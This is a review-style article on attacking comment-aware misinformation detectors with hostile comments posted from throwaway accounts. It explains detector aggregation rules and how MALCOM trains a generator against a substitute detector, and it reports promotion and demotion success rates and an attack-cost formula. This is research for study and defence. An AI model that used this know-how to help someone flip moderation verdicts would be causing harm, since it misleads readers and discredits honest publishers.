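# Manipulating social media misinformation detectors through comments from cheap accounts

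## How misinformation detectors use comments

A misinformation detector is a program that estimates whether a news post is true or false. Most detectors are classifiers, which researchers train on posts that fact-checkers have already judged. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its verdicts match the fact-checkers' as often as possible. The trained classifier then estimates the probability that a new post is false. A content-only detector uses only the post itself, while a comment-aware detector also uses the comments other users have left under it.

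Only the publisher can change an article, but almost anyone with an account can comment on it and so add to the evidence behind a comment-aware detector's verdict. A hostile comment is one that someone posts to change that verdict. Its author may want false news to pass as real (promotion) or real news to be flagged as false (demotion). *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) described the first such attack on neural network detectors. How well such an attack can work depends on what the detector takes from comments and how it combines them.

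### What comments carry

The text of a false story often has few signs of being false, because its author wrote it to pass as news, but readers may know things that the text does not show. *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes an article which reported that the Obama administration had granted US citizenship to 2,500 Iranians as part of the Iran nuclear deal. A commenter raised an objection that no classifier could have learned from the article's style: a president has no power to grant citizenship, which would take an act of Congress.

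Few comments are as useful as that one, and detectors also use vaguer signals. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) lists stance, emotion and credibility. Stance is whether a comment supports, denies or questions the story. False stories tend to divide their readers, and denials and questions suggest that a story is false. Emotion matters because publishers of false news often want a wide audience, and news that stirs awe, anger or anxiety spreads further. Credibility matters because a story is more likely to be doubtful when the posts surrounding it are doubtful.

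Comments also arrive fast. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, analysed 2.2 million comments under 1,841 misleading posts. They classified about 15% of the comments as fact-checking, which required a comment to challenge the post and give a reason or some evidence, so "fake news!" alone did not count. The median post received its first fact-checking comment within about six minutes, while the median Community Note (a correction that X's volunteers write and rate) came 9.7 hours after the post. The language model used to classify the comments matched human annotators' labels on 91% of a small test set, but it classified comments by whether they tried to correct the post, without checking whether the correction was right, so a well-argued false correction would also count.

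Ordinary users seem to be careful about disputing posts. In *Social Correction on Social Media*, Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 150 Australian undergraduates 20 posts, half of them false, and asked how they would respond. The students disputed posts less readily than they endorsed them, and their disputes were more reliable than their endorsements. The sample was narrow, with an average age of 19, but the result fits the practice of treating doubt in the comments as a strong signal. It also suggests that a detector will often have only a few honest doubters to rely on.

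### From many comments to one signal

The number of comments varies from post to post, but a classifier needs an input of fixed size. A detector that uses comments therefore converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its wording, and then combines all the vectors into one using an aggregation rule. This rule largely determines how much one more comment can change the detector's prediction.

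The simplest way to combine comments is to average their encodings. One detector in Le and colleagues' experiments encodes each comment with a convolutional neural network, which responds to short runs of words. It then averages the encodings and joins the average to a vector for the article. Each of n comments has a weight of 1/n in the average, regardless of its content or author.

*Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019) applies a similar rule to emotions, comparing those in the article with those in the comments. The review *Emotion Detection for Misinformation* (2023) explains that the method takes both the mean and the maximum of each emotion over the comments. An attacker could lower the mean for anger by adding calm comments, but a single furious comment can set the maximum, and adding calm ones won't lower it.

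Neither rule considers order or timing. *CSI* (Ruchansky, Seo and Liu, 2017) uses both. The system is named after its three modules, Capture, Score and Integrate. Capture groups users' posts about an article into hourly bins. For each bin, it records the number of posts, the time since the last bin with any posts, the average features of the users involved, and a vector representing what they wrote. A recurrent neural network then processes the bins in order, updating an internal state at each step. The final state summarises the whole response to the article.

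Score links users who have engaged with the same articles and uses the pattern of links to compute a suspicion score for each user. Integrate averages the scores of everyone who engaged with the article being judged, combines this average with the summary from Capture, and produces the verdict. In the data that Ruchansky and colleagues used, the most suspicious accounts were among the earliest to engage with false stories, often in quick bursts. But the score depends on an account's record across many articles. A throwaway account is a cheap account that its owner doesn't mind losing, and it has little or no history to score.

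dEFEND, the detector of Shu and colleagues, weighs comments by their relation to the article. A recurrent network first runs over each sentence of the article forwards and backwards, and a set of learned weights favours the words that contribute most to the verdict (in a false claim about Michelle Obama, the word "vulgar"). Another network then runs over the sentences, so that the vector for each sentence also reflects its neighbours. Comments are short and go through the word stage only. The article is now a matrix S with one column for each of its N sentences, and the comments form a matrix C with one column for each of the T comments.

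The next step is co-attention, which compares every comment with every sentence:

F = tanh(CᵀWS)

Here W is a matrix of weights that the detector learns in training, and the function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. F has T rows and N columns, so each entry expresses how closely one comment bears on one sentence. dEFEND uses F to pass information both ways: the representation of a comment takes in the sentences it relates to, and the representation of a sentence takes in the comments. From these representations the detector computes one weight per comment and one per sentence, and a softmax function makes each set of weights positive and makes it sum to one. The comment signal is then a weighted sum,

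ĉ = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_T c_T

where c₁ is the vector of the first comment and a₁ its weight. dEFEND forms a sentence signal in the same way, joins the two signals and turns them into a probability.

In the citizenship story, dEFEND gave a weight of 0.0160 to the comment about the president's powers and 0.0080 to a stray fragment, "Walkaway from their". It ranked the two sensibly, but half the weight of the best comment is a lot for a meaningless fragment. Crowd workers compared dEFEND's top five comments with a rival system's for 50 false stories and preferred dEFEND's in 98 of 150 judgements.

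Co-attention is now common in this field; *EMIF* (2024), another detector that uses it, calls it "a widely adopted technique". Co-attention is more selective than an average, but the weights sum to one, so a new comment that gains weight takes it from the others. dEFEND derives the weights from wording alone, so a hostile comment aimed at the article's main claim could receive more than an equal share.

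### Datasets and measures

Experiments on these detectors, and on attacks against them, use a small number of datasets. PolitiFact and GossipCop are named after fact-checking websites for politics and celebrity news. Both are part of FakeNewsNet, which pairs articles with comments from Twitter. PHEME contains Twitter posts about nine breaking news events, sorted into rumours and non-rumours. Several datasets come from the Chinese platform Weibo, including Weibo16 and Weibo20, which *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses. According to *Belief-Sim* (2026), RumourEval contains true and false rumours about eight major news events and natural disasters. Its 2019 edition also labels the stance of the replies.

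Researchers filter datasets before running experiments, so studies that use the same dataset can work with rather different data. Shu and colleagues use 5,816 articles from GossipCop, and Le and colleagues use 4,792. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, use only 2,411 and keep at most ten comments per post.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | As used by |
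|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Political news with Twitter comments | 415 articles, 89,999 comments | Shu and colleagues |
| GossipCop | Celebrity news with Twitter comments | 5,816 articles, 231,269 comments | Shu and colleagues |
| PHEME | Rumours and non-rumours on Twitter | 5,476 posts, 52,612 comments | Le and colleagues |
| Weibo | Discussion topics with users' posts | 4,664 topics, 3,752,459 posts | Ruchansky and colleagues |
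| RumourEval | Rumours with replies | 446 posts, about 8 comments each | Wan and colleagues |

Accuracy is the share of posts that a detector judges correctly. It can make a useless detector look better than it is. For example, a program that called every article in the larger GossipCop set true would be right 62% of the time. F1 reduces this problem by combining precision (the share of posts flagged as false that really are false) with recall (the share of false posts that the detector flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either part is low. On GossipCop, dEFEND had a precision of 0.729 and a recall of 0.782, which gives an F1 of 0.755.

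The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of posts the detector judged correctly before the attack that it judges wrongly afterwards. If a detector is right on 80 of 100 posts, an attack success rate of 50% leaves it right on 40, assuming the attack doesn't correct any of its earlier mistakes. The definition varies between papers. Tong and colleagues count a flip in either direction, while Le and colleagues choose the attacker's target verdict in advance and measure how often the detector gives it.

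### How much comments help

If comments didn't make detectors more accurate, developers could deal with hostile comments by not using comments at all. Results on whether comments improve accuracy are mixed, but they follow a pattern.

The dEFEND paper reports larger gains. Shu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component of the detector at a time, and found that performance fell on both PolitiFact and GossipCop without comments. They chart that loss but don't state its size, and the percentages in their text (accuracy down 6.6% on PolitiFact and 6.8% on GossipCop) are for the variant without the article. Comparing dEFEND with HAN, a content-only detector that encodes articles in much the same way, gives a better idea of what comments contributed. HAN reached an accuracy of 0.837 on PolitiFact and 0.742 on GossipCop, while dEFEND reached 0.904 and 0.808, a gain of almost seven percentage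 points on each. The PolitiFact figure is less reliable because the test set was a quarter of 415 articles, or about 104, so seven points amount to about seven articles, although Shu and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits.

Wan and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from comments. They tested BERT and DeBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of general text, on ten datasets with and without comments. Comments improved accuracy by an average of 0.78% for BERT and 0.56% for DeBERTa in relative terms, or 0.56 and 0.43 percentage points. Three of the ten datasets concern hate speech or sarcasm. On the seven that concern misinformation, the average gain was only about 0.2 percentage points for BERT and 0.1 for DeBERTa.

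On PHEME, scores even fell when comments were added, from 87.2% to 86.4% for BERT and from 82.4% to 81.5% for DeBERTa. The clearest benefit was on GossipCop, where DeBERTa's score rose from 76.6% to 78.7% with comments. The standard deviation across test runs ranged from under one point to almost six, so most of these differences are too small to mean much.

The number of comments and the strength of the text model probably explain most of the gap between the papers. The PolitiFact articles in the dEFEND experiments had over 200 comments each on average, while those in Wan and colleagues' version had fewer than eight. A text model that already classifies articles well also leaves less for comments to add. In Wan and colleagues' tests, BERT without comments reached 94.0% on PolitiFact, compared with 84.3% for dEFEND with comments.

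Other ablations fall in between. In *Bridging Cognition and Emotion* (2025), removing comments lowered performance by 3.02% on PHEME and 4.72% on PolitiFact. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) removed comments and reposts together, which lowered F1 to 77.3%, and found that the reposts carried more of the evidence. CSI gained more from information about accounts than from timing. On Twitter data, its accuracy was 0.847 with the text of users' posts, 0.854 once Ruchansky and colleagues added timing, and 0.892 once they added information about who was posting.

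On these datasets, a developer with a strong text model would lose little accuracy by ignoring comments. But in a detector that does use them, comments can strongly influence individual verdicts even when average accuracy barely changes. An attacker can try to change these verdicts, including many that the detector would have gotten right from the article alone.

### A worked example

A toy detector makes the arithmetic visible. All its numbers are invented. It gives each comment a score between −1, for a comment that vouches for the story, and +1, for one that rejects it, and then computes

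score = 0.4 + 2 × (mean comment score)

The 0.4 comes from the article's text. A positive total score means "false", and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

For example, a false story might have eight genuine comments that are mildly doubtful, each scoring +0.3. Their mean is 0.3, the total is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the detector puts the probability of "false" at 73%. Someone who wants to promote the story then posts hostile comments that score −1 each. Five of them bring the total to zero, and a sixth makes it negative, which changes the verdict to "true".

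| Genuine comments | Hostile comments | Mean comment score | Total score | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 8 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 47% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 2 | 2 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 43% |

When a detector averages comments, the effect of an attack depends on the attack ratio, the number of hostile comments divided by the number already present. In this example, the verdict flips once the ratio passes 0.625, however many comments there are. The attacker therefore needs more comments in a larger discussion. Two hostile comments are enough under a post with two genuine ones, while a post with 80 genuine comments takes 51.

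If the detector used learned weights instead of an average, and gave each hostile comment twice the weight of a genuine one, the attacker would need three hostile comments instead of six. If it gave each hostile comment half the weight, the attacker would need eleven. Comments can never subtract more than 2 from the total, so if the article's text contributed more than 2, no number of hostile comments would change the verdict.

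The example also shows why newly published posts are the easiest targets. When a post has no other comments, a single hostile one supplies the entire comment signal, and in the toy detector it lowers the probability of "false" to 17%. Le and colleagues ran their main tests on articles without comments and called this the most optimistic scenario for an attack. New posts are also harder to classify even without an attack if the detector learned from long discussions, because *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts* (2025) reports a significant decline in performance when the number of comments at test time differs from the number in training.

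Detectors are most useful early, when a story still has few comments. Suhang Wang, who co-wrote dEFEND, said of false news in a Penn State article, "within a few hours, we want to detect it." Ruchansky and colleagues, however, tested CSI on engagement records that span an average of 1,983 hours (about twelve weeks) per article on Twitter and 1,808 hours (about eleven weeks) on Weibo. Waiting for more comments makes the verdict more expensive to flip, but it also gives the story longer to spread.

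## What it means to attack without access to the article or the model

An attacker with only a new social media account can try to change a misinformation detector's verdict on a news story by posting comments. The attacker can't rewrite the story, as a newspaper editor could, or look inside the detector, as an engineer at the company could. How well comments alone work depends on what else the attacker knows, and "no access" can mean several different things.

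### Kinds of access

Outsiders cannot edit the article, but they may have access to the detector's parameters, output or training data. An attacker who can see the parameters, the numbers the detector learned in training, can calculate how a given comment would change the verdict. An attacker with query access can submit posts and see the detector's output, but not its parameters. An attacker who knows the training data can build a substitute detector and test comments on it in private.

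NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes queries that return a confidence score from queries that return only a label. Scores are more useful to an attacker because they show the detector's confidence falling before its verdict changes. Recent attack methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A platform that displays warning labels gives everyone limited query access, since anyone can comment on a post and watch whether its label changes. But each query is a public comment, and other people's comments may change the verdict in the meantime. Posting hundreds of comments would be slow and easy to notice.

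The attacker also needs accounts. *Combating Fake News* (2019) notes that people create throwaway accounts to promote false stories and avoid detection. Thai Le, MALCOM's lead author, said in Penn State's *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments* that attackers "can easily use random accounts on social media". Accounts give the attacker only partial control over what the detector reads, because the attacker can't delete other people's comments.

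### White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks

By NIST's definition, a white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and training data. This could happen if a platform adopted a publicly available detector without retraining it, since anyone could then download a copy and test comments on it. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

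A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For example, a platform might announce that it trained its detector on PolitiFact's verdicts but keep the detector secret. An attacker could collect the same verdicts and train a substitute.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works. For example, an attacker might know only that a platform labels some posts as false, and try out comments to see which labels change. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, also let the black-box attacker see inputs and outputs and make repeated queries. Le and colleagues allow the attacker no feedback from the target, because they assume that platforms would not open such an important system to public queries.

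### The training data that both sides share

Le and colleagues also give the attacker an advantage in their black-box tests. They use a substitute detector to produce comments and then try them on five other detectors, but the substitute and all five targets were trained on the same articles and comments. The articles used to test the attack were new to both the attacker and the target detectors.

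The researchers assume for simplicity that the attacker and the platform have identical training sets. They expect the two sets to overlap heavily in practice, because reliable labels for false news are scarce and fact-checkers publish their verdicts to inform the public. A platform therefore has good reason to train on the same verdicts that an attacker can download.

The simplification matters because detectors learn the quirks of their data. Suppose that in one dataset the comments under false stories happen to mention a certain television show. Two detectors trained on that dataset may both learn to treat the show's name as a sign of falsehood. A comment that exploits this quirk would mislead both, but it may not affect a detector trained on a platform's own records. Le and colleagues left for future work whether attacks carry over between datasets and whether comments learned from political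 news would also work on health news. They also advise platforms to build private training sets, even if that means having fewer examples, which suggests that they expected shared data to help attackers.

The substitute had data in common with the targets. It also encoded the article's text with the same ready-made program as every target that read the article, and it was the same type of recurrent network as one of the five targets. NIST lists access to similar data and knowledge of how a system represents its inputs as typical grey-box assumptions, so these were grey-box tests by its definitions.

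| Setting | Parameters | Queries | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, as NIST defines it | Known | Unlimited, on a private copy | Known |
| Grey-box, as NIST defines it | Sometimes known | Varies | Often similar data |
| Black-box, as Alsmadi and colleagues define it | Unknown | Allowed | Unknown |
| Black-box tests by Le and colleagues | Unknown | None | Identical |

Keeping a detector secret doesn't rule out an attack. NIST describes how researchers got past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of it and using what they learned against the real one.

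### Other ways to mislead a detector

Earlier research mostly studied attacks by publishers. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tested Fakebox, a detector that judges how an article is written. They took real articles that Fakebox had passed and made them false by hand. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered its score by only 0.0073, on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the people in a sentence, so that a gangster shoots a policeman instead of the reverse, made no difference because the words were the same. Joining two unrelated articles, which had scored 0.7151 and 0.7652, produced one that scored 0.8585.

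These edits change whether the article is true without changing the detector's verdict, whereas a hostile comment changes the verdict without changing the article. Zhou and colleagues propose checking an article's claims against a store of known facts. This would therefore address their own attack directly, but it would help against hostile comments only if the detector then relied less on comments.

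Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, simulated unreliable publishers that copied sentences from mainstream news into their own articles. Classifiers trained only once got worse, while those retrained every week recovered within weeks. The copied text also distracts readers from the publisher's message, unless the publisher hides it. Someone who attacks through comments can leave the message intact because they don't have to change the article.

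Accounts can do more than comment. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023) trains simulated agents by trial and error to attack detectors that rely on a post's social context. In mass false reporting, many accounts use a platform's complaint button to get a post removed. This can serve the same purpose as demotion, but it depends on the number of complaints, and the attacker may not have to write anything.

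Using a comment to mislead a detector is a separate aim from persuading human readers. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasion tailored to an audience separately from comments that mislead detectors. One comment can do both, but researchers measure persuasion by what readers believe and a comment attack by what the detector outputs. A comment may therefore change the detector's verdict even if no reader finds it convincing.

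A comment attack targets a detector that has already been trained, whereas data poisoning corrupts the examples a detector learns from. The two overlap if the platform later retrains the detector on posts that carry hostile comments. The retrained detector may even learn to resist such comments if fact-checkers label the posts, but it may repeat its earlier mistakes if the platform uses the detector's own verdicts as labels.

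Horne and colleagues also tested poisoning to discredit honest publishers. In their simulation, unreliable sources published proper news for up to eight weeks so that a classifier that labels articles by source would learn to associate it with unreliable sources. The attack mostly failed. The classifier let the unreliable sources' articles through but wrongly flagged few mainstream ones, and it recovered almost as soon as the attack ended. The sources also had to stop publishing their usual content during the attack.

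### Promotion and demotion

Comments offer a cheaper way to discredit honest publishers. If a local newspaper correctly reports that a factory has polluted a river, someone working for the factory might post comments like those that usually appear under hoaxes, causing the detector to flag the report as false. This attack is called demotion. In promotion, comments make the detector accept a false report. For example, someone who has bet against a bank's shares might promote a website's false report that the bank is about to fail.

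Le and colleagues illustrate demotion with an article that *The Guardian* posted on Twitter in June 2018. Their detector judged the article correctly until they added one generated comment. The comment was an eight-word remark about someone's politics and did not dispute anything in the article.

Tong and colleagues attacked GenFEND, a detector that supplements users' comments with comments from a language model, and measured the success rates of demotion and promotion separately. Demotion succeeded on 36.4% of posts in Weibo16, 39.0% in Weibo20 and 54.5% in RumourEval. Promotion succeeded on 47.9% in Weibo16, 31.6% in Weibo20 and 50.0% in RumourEval, so neither was consistently easier. The RumourEval test set has only 55 posts, so the difference there means little.

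Even at equal success rates, demotion puts more publishers at risk than promotion does, because it can affect anyone who publishes something true. A promotion attack needs a false story and mainly harms the readers who believe it. If 900 of 1,000 posts are true and a detector judges 80% of each kind correctly, an attacker can try to demote 720 true posts but can try to promote only 80 false ones.

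An honest publisher also has little defence. Writing more carefully may not help, since the text isn't the problem, and closing the comments would shut out genuine corrections too. The publisher may not be able to tell that an attack has taken place, because detectors also mislabel real articles without one. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Fakebox wrongly marked 56% of the unaltered real articles on which it reached a verdict. Le and colleagues add that demoting a story can damage the credibility of the news organisations and public figures who share it, and create distrust more widely.

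### Hard cases

The publisher of a false story might leave its text unchanged and praise it from a second account. This is still a comment attack, even though the attacker also controls the article. The publisher can comment first, when a single comment has the most influence, and can write the article and the comments to suit each other. Experiments that give the attacker no control over the article therefore probably underestimate what a publisher could do.

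A reader who honestly mistakes a true story for a hoax may flip the detector's verdict by saying so in a comment, just as an attacker would. A filter that reads only the text can't detect the difference in intent, though a platform may consider intent when it decides whether to suspend an account. Le and colleagues used real comments this way in CopyCat, a simple attack that takes a comment from a related article and posts it under the target. Wei and colleagues also note that selected comments from real users can serve as an attack without generating new text.

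In the reverse case, a volunteer posts an accurate correction under a false story, hoping to change the detector's classification from wrong to right. Experiments don't count this as a successful attack, because they start from posts that the detector classified correctly.

### The argument for concern

The argument that outsiders can cheaply change the verdicts of real detectors has five premises:

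1. Some verdicts depend on comments.
2. Outsiders can post comments that the detector will read.
3. Comments that mislead one detector also mislead others.
4. Accounts and text are cheap.
5. Defences cannot separate hostile comments from ordinary ones well enough to stop the attack.

An attacker who can see the model's parameters or make enough queries doesn't need the third premise, but an outsider who can do neither needs all five. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 33% sure that all five are true. The premises probably aren't independent, since a platform that relies heavily on comments has more reason to invest in filtering them.

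To test whether verdicts depend on comments, researchers can keep a post fixed, vary the comments and count how often the verdict changes. Average accuracy can hide this effect, because comments may correct some verdicts and spoil others. Evidence about real platforms must also show that the detectors in use take comments as input. Comments couldn't change the verdict if a detector ignored them or if the article's text always outweighed them.

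Open comment sections support the second premise. It would fail if only verified users could comment, which Le and colleagues suggest as a defence, or if the detector classified the article only once, before any comments arrived.

The best evidence for the third premise would come from attacking a target that differs from the substitute in both design and training data. NIST cites research suggesting that attacks transfer because different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories, but the overlap between any two detectors has to be measured. The experiment also needs a control group of ordinary comments chosen at random, because almost any added comment will flip a few verdicts. Preparing comments against a substitute helps only if they flip more verdicts than the control comments do.

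Cheapness depends on more than the price of an account. If an attempt takes n comments, an account costs a and lasts for k comments, the text of each comment costs t, and a share s of attempts succeed, then

average cost per changed verdict = n × (a/k + t) / s

In an invented example, an attack takes six comments, each $1 account lasts for two comments, the text is free, and half of attempts succeed. Each attempt then costs $3, so a successful attack costs $6 on average. Evidence of low prices and long-lived accounts would support the premise that the attack is cheap. Quick removal of new accounts would weaken it, because each account would post fewer comments and the cost would rise.

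A test of defences has to measure how many hostile comments a filter removes and how many genuine ones. The attackers in the test should know about the defence and adapt to it, since NIST notes that published defences have repeatedly worked against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. The test should also include crude attacks. NIST describes a study of 4,600 web page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to evade detection, with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. The fifth premise would be false if a defence removed most hostile comments from both adaptive and crude attacks and kept nearly all the genuine ones.

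## Comments optimised against a substitute detector

An attacker who can neither see nor query a platform's detector can optimise comments against a substitute and post them in the hope that they will also mislead the real one. Le and colleagues automated this with MALCOM, a program that learns from the substitute what to write, and later researchers still compare their own comment attacks with it. Its best-known result is that the comments made unseen detectors classify news as real about 90% of the time. That figure does not isolate the comments' effect, because detectors in the same tests often classified news as real without any optimised comment.

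### How MALCOM learns to write

At the centre of MALCOM is a generator, a small language model that takes an article and writes a comment one word at a time. Each word depends on the article, on the words before it and on a random input z, so the same article with a different z gets a different comment. The probability of a comment with T words is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(c) = p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × … × p(c_T | all earlier words)

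Every factor also depends on the article and on z.

Le and colleagues first train the generator to imitate real comments on real articles, adjusting its parameters to make those comments more probable. After this stage it can produce something like an ordinary Twitter reply, but it has not yet been trained to sway a detector's verdict. They then train it for style, relevance and effect on the substitute detector, cycling through these aims until the generator stops improving.

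For style, Le and colleagues pair the generator with another network, a discriminator, which learns to tell real comments from generated ones while the generator learns to make that harder. For relevance, training reduces a statistical distance between the generated comments and the headlines of real articles. They chose headlines over full articles because headlines are short, sum up the story and, according to earlier research, matter more than the text when people decide what to comment on or share. Style and relevance help the attack indirectly, since a platform might delete misspelled or irrelevant comments before its detector read them.

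The effect on the substitute has its own penalty. Suppose the attacker wants to promote a false article, and let f be the substitute's probability that the article is false once the generated comment is in place. The penalty is then

L_attack = −log(1 − f)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.30 when f is 0.9 and 0.11 when f is 0.1, so training pushes f down. For demotion, the penalty is −log f, which pushes f up.

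The attacker owns the substitute and can therefore calculate how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would change f. Words are discrete, which complicates this calculation, because a program can't change a word by 1% as it can a number. MALCOM uses an approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which in effect gives the substitute a blend of possible words during training, so that small changes in the generator produce small changes in f.

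The generator's total penalty is the sum of its penalties for imitation, style, relevance and attack, weighted equally. After training, it can generate comments for new articles without using the substitute detector again. In the experiments, Le and colleagues generated several comments for each article and used the one closest to the article's topic, even if another might have shifted the detector's verdict more.

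### What each aim contributes

Le and colleagues removed parts of the training and measured the comments again to separate the effects of these aims. The table gives their results on GossipCop, with success measured against the substitute detector. "Style" covers both style and relevance training. Quality is the BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with human-written comments.

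| Training | Quality | Topic relevance | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.645 | 0.727 | 39% |
| Imitation and style | 0.741 | 0.769 | 43% |
| Imitation and attack | 0.740 | 0.659 | 99% |
| All parts | 0.759 | 0.730 | 98% |

Attack training raised the success rate of fluent, relevant comments from 43% to 98%. With attack training in place, style training no longer raised success against the substitute, and its purpose was to maintain comment quality. A generator given only attack training tended to end up repeating a few words. On PHEME, leaving out style training raised white-box success from 97% to 100% but lowered quality from 0.776 to 0.517.

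Disguising the comments through style training can also lower the attack's success rate. Against dEFEND on PHEME, comments from the version without style training succeeded 86.5% of the time, and those from the full version succeeded 76.0% of the time.

The quality and relevance scores are less reliable than the success rates. On GossipCop, genuine comments scored 0.650 for quality, below MALCOM's 0.759. Le and colleagues attribute this to people's more varied vocabulary, so a high score reflects conventional phrasing more than good writing. Their printed formula for relevance probably contains a misprint. It subtracts the similarity from one, which would give less relevant comments higher scores, yet they treat higher scores as better.

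### The main tests

Le and colleagues used 4,792 articles from GossipCop and 5,476 posts from PHEME, and held out a tenth of each for testing (about 480 articles and 550 posts). PHEME has no article texts, so they used headlines instead. The substitute detector was a recurrent network that reads comments in order. The five target detectors were another recurrent network of the same design, a convolutional network that averages comments after encoding them, TextCNN (which averages them before encoding), dEFEND, and CSI without its information about accounts.

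These detectors were weak, with accuracy between 65% and 76% on GossipCop and between 61% and 78% on PHEME. Non-rumours make up 64% of PHEME, so the reduced CSI, at 61%, did worse than labelling every post a non-rumour. A detector that is often unsure has many verdicts close to the dividing line, where a small shift in its score can change them.

The posts in the main tests also had no comments of their own, so the hostile comment was the only input to the reduced CSI, which doesn't read the article. The GossipCop articles averaged about 24 comments each, so the detectors were trained on posts with discussions and then tested on posts without them.

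The next table shows how often each detector classified the news as real. BASELINE is a row in Le and colleagues' results. CopyCat posts a comment copied at random from a related article that has the label the attacker wants.

| Detector | GossipCop: BASELINE | GossipCop: CopyCat | GossipCop: MALCOM | PHEME: BASELINE | PHEME: CopyCat | PHEME: MALCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute (white-box) | 42% | 50% | 98% | 53% | 78% | 97% |
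| Recurrent network | 51% | 69% | 96% | 51% | 78% | 89% |
| Convolutional network | 50% | 69% | 94% | 50% | 77% | 89% |
| CSI without accounts | 52% | 67% | 91% | 61% | 82% | 89% |
| TextCNN | 55% | 77% | 88% | 54% | 72% | 89% |
| dEFEND | 65% | 80% | 91% | 54% | 64% | 76% |

MALCOM averages 89% over the ten black-box results, which Le and colleagues round to 90%. The lowest result was 76%, against dEFEND on PHEME. For demotion, they report white-box success of about 92% on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. They don't report black-box demotion rates for individual detectors, so the detailed evidence that MALCOM's comments carry over from one detector to another is for promotion.

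### What the success rates count

Le and colleagues define success as how often the detector gives the attacker's chosen verdict on articles that it "should have otherwise predicted correctly". This definition is ambiguous. Read strictly, it would count only false articles that the detector had flagged when applied to a promotion attack, so each success would be a changed verdict. Read loosely, it would also count true articles, so the attacker would get credit whenever the detector labelled one as real, even though it would have done so without the attack.

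A definition of the BASELINE row would show which reading is right, but Le and colleagues don't give one, and neither does *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Le, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the results. On the strict reading, leaving a post alone would score zero, so a BASELINE of 42% to 65% would have to come from adding some ordinary comment. The loose reading allows a simpler explanation, that BASELINE is the score for leaving the post alone. About 60% of the GossipCop articles are true, so a detector that was equally accurate on true and false articles would score about 60% before any attack, which is within the range in the table.

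If BASELINE does measure the verdicts that already suited the attacker, a better measure is the share of the remaining verdicts that the attack changed. With a success rate s and a baseline b, that share is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

as long as no verdict moves the other way. MALCOM's black-box average of 89%, with an average baseline of 54%, becomes 77%. The result for dEFEND on PHEME falls from 76% to 47%. White-box success on GossipCop hardly changes, going from 98% to 97%.

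Under the strict reading, the 89% still holds, but the detectors look worse because ordinary comments would then reverse about half of their correct classifications. Such detectors would be so unstable on new posts that an attacker would hardly need MALCOM. On either reading, 54% is the baseline for judging what the optimisation achieved.

CopyCat's black-box average is 74%, more than halfway from that figure to MALCOM's, and it uses no generator and no training against a substitute. The choice of comment still matters. Le and colleagues also tested methods that edit an existing text, which averaged 89% when they started from a CopyCat comment, 78% from a comment already under the target and 75% from the target's headline.

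Small gaps between methods mean little in these tests. CopyCat doesn't use a detector's parameters, so it should do about equally well against the substitute and the other recurrent network of the same design. But on GossipCop it scored 50% against the substitute and 69% against the other network, even though each figure is an average over three runs. MALCOM's lead over CopyCat is unlikely to be due to chance, however, because MALCOM scored higher in all ten black-box comparisons, by between 7 and 27 percentage points.

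### Posts that already have comments

Le and colleagues tested the attack on older posts by using GossipCop articles that already had comments, up to a maximum of 20. In the white-box tests, MALCOM succeeded at least 80% of the time at an attack ratio of 40%, or two hostile comments for every five existing ones. UniTrigger, which puts a short optimised phrase in front of a copied comment, needed as many hostile comments as existing ones to do as well.

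Black-box results varied more. At ratios above 40%, MALCOM's success rose as the discussion grew. Because the ratio was fixed, longer discussions received more hostile comments. At a ratio of 50%, a post with four comments receives two hostile ones and a post with 20 receives ten. The attacker can't check how an unseen detector will respond to any one comment, and some will have no effect, but a larger batch probably has a more dependable average effect.

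Two features of these tests favour the attacker. First, the hostile comments came last, and the white-box target was a recurrent network, which may give recent comments more weight. On a live post, genuine comments would keep arriving after the hostile ones. Second, the test stopped at 20 comments, so the largest attack at a 40% ratio used eight hostile comments. A post with 500 comments would need 200 at the same ratio.

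A limit on how many comments a detector reads could help or hurt the attacker. Le and colleagues measured their detectors' accuracy on the first ten comments of each article. If a platform's detector also read only the first ten, an attacker's early comments would stay in its input however long the discussion became, but comments after the tenth would have no effect.

### Genuine comments chosen by their influence

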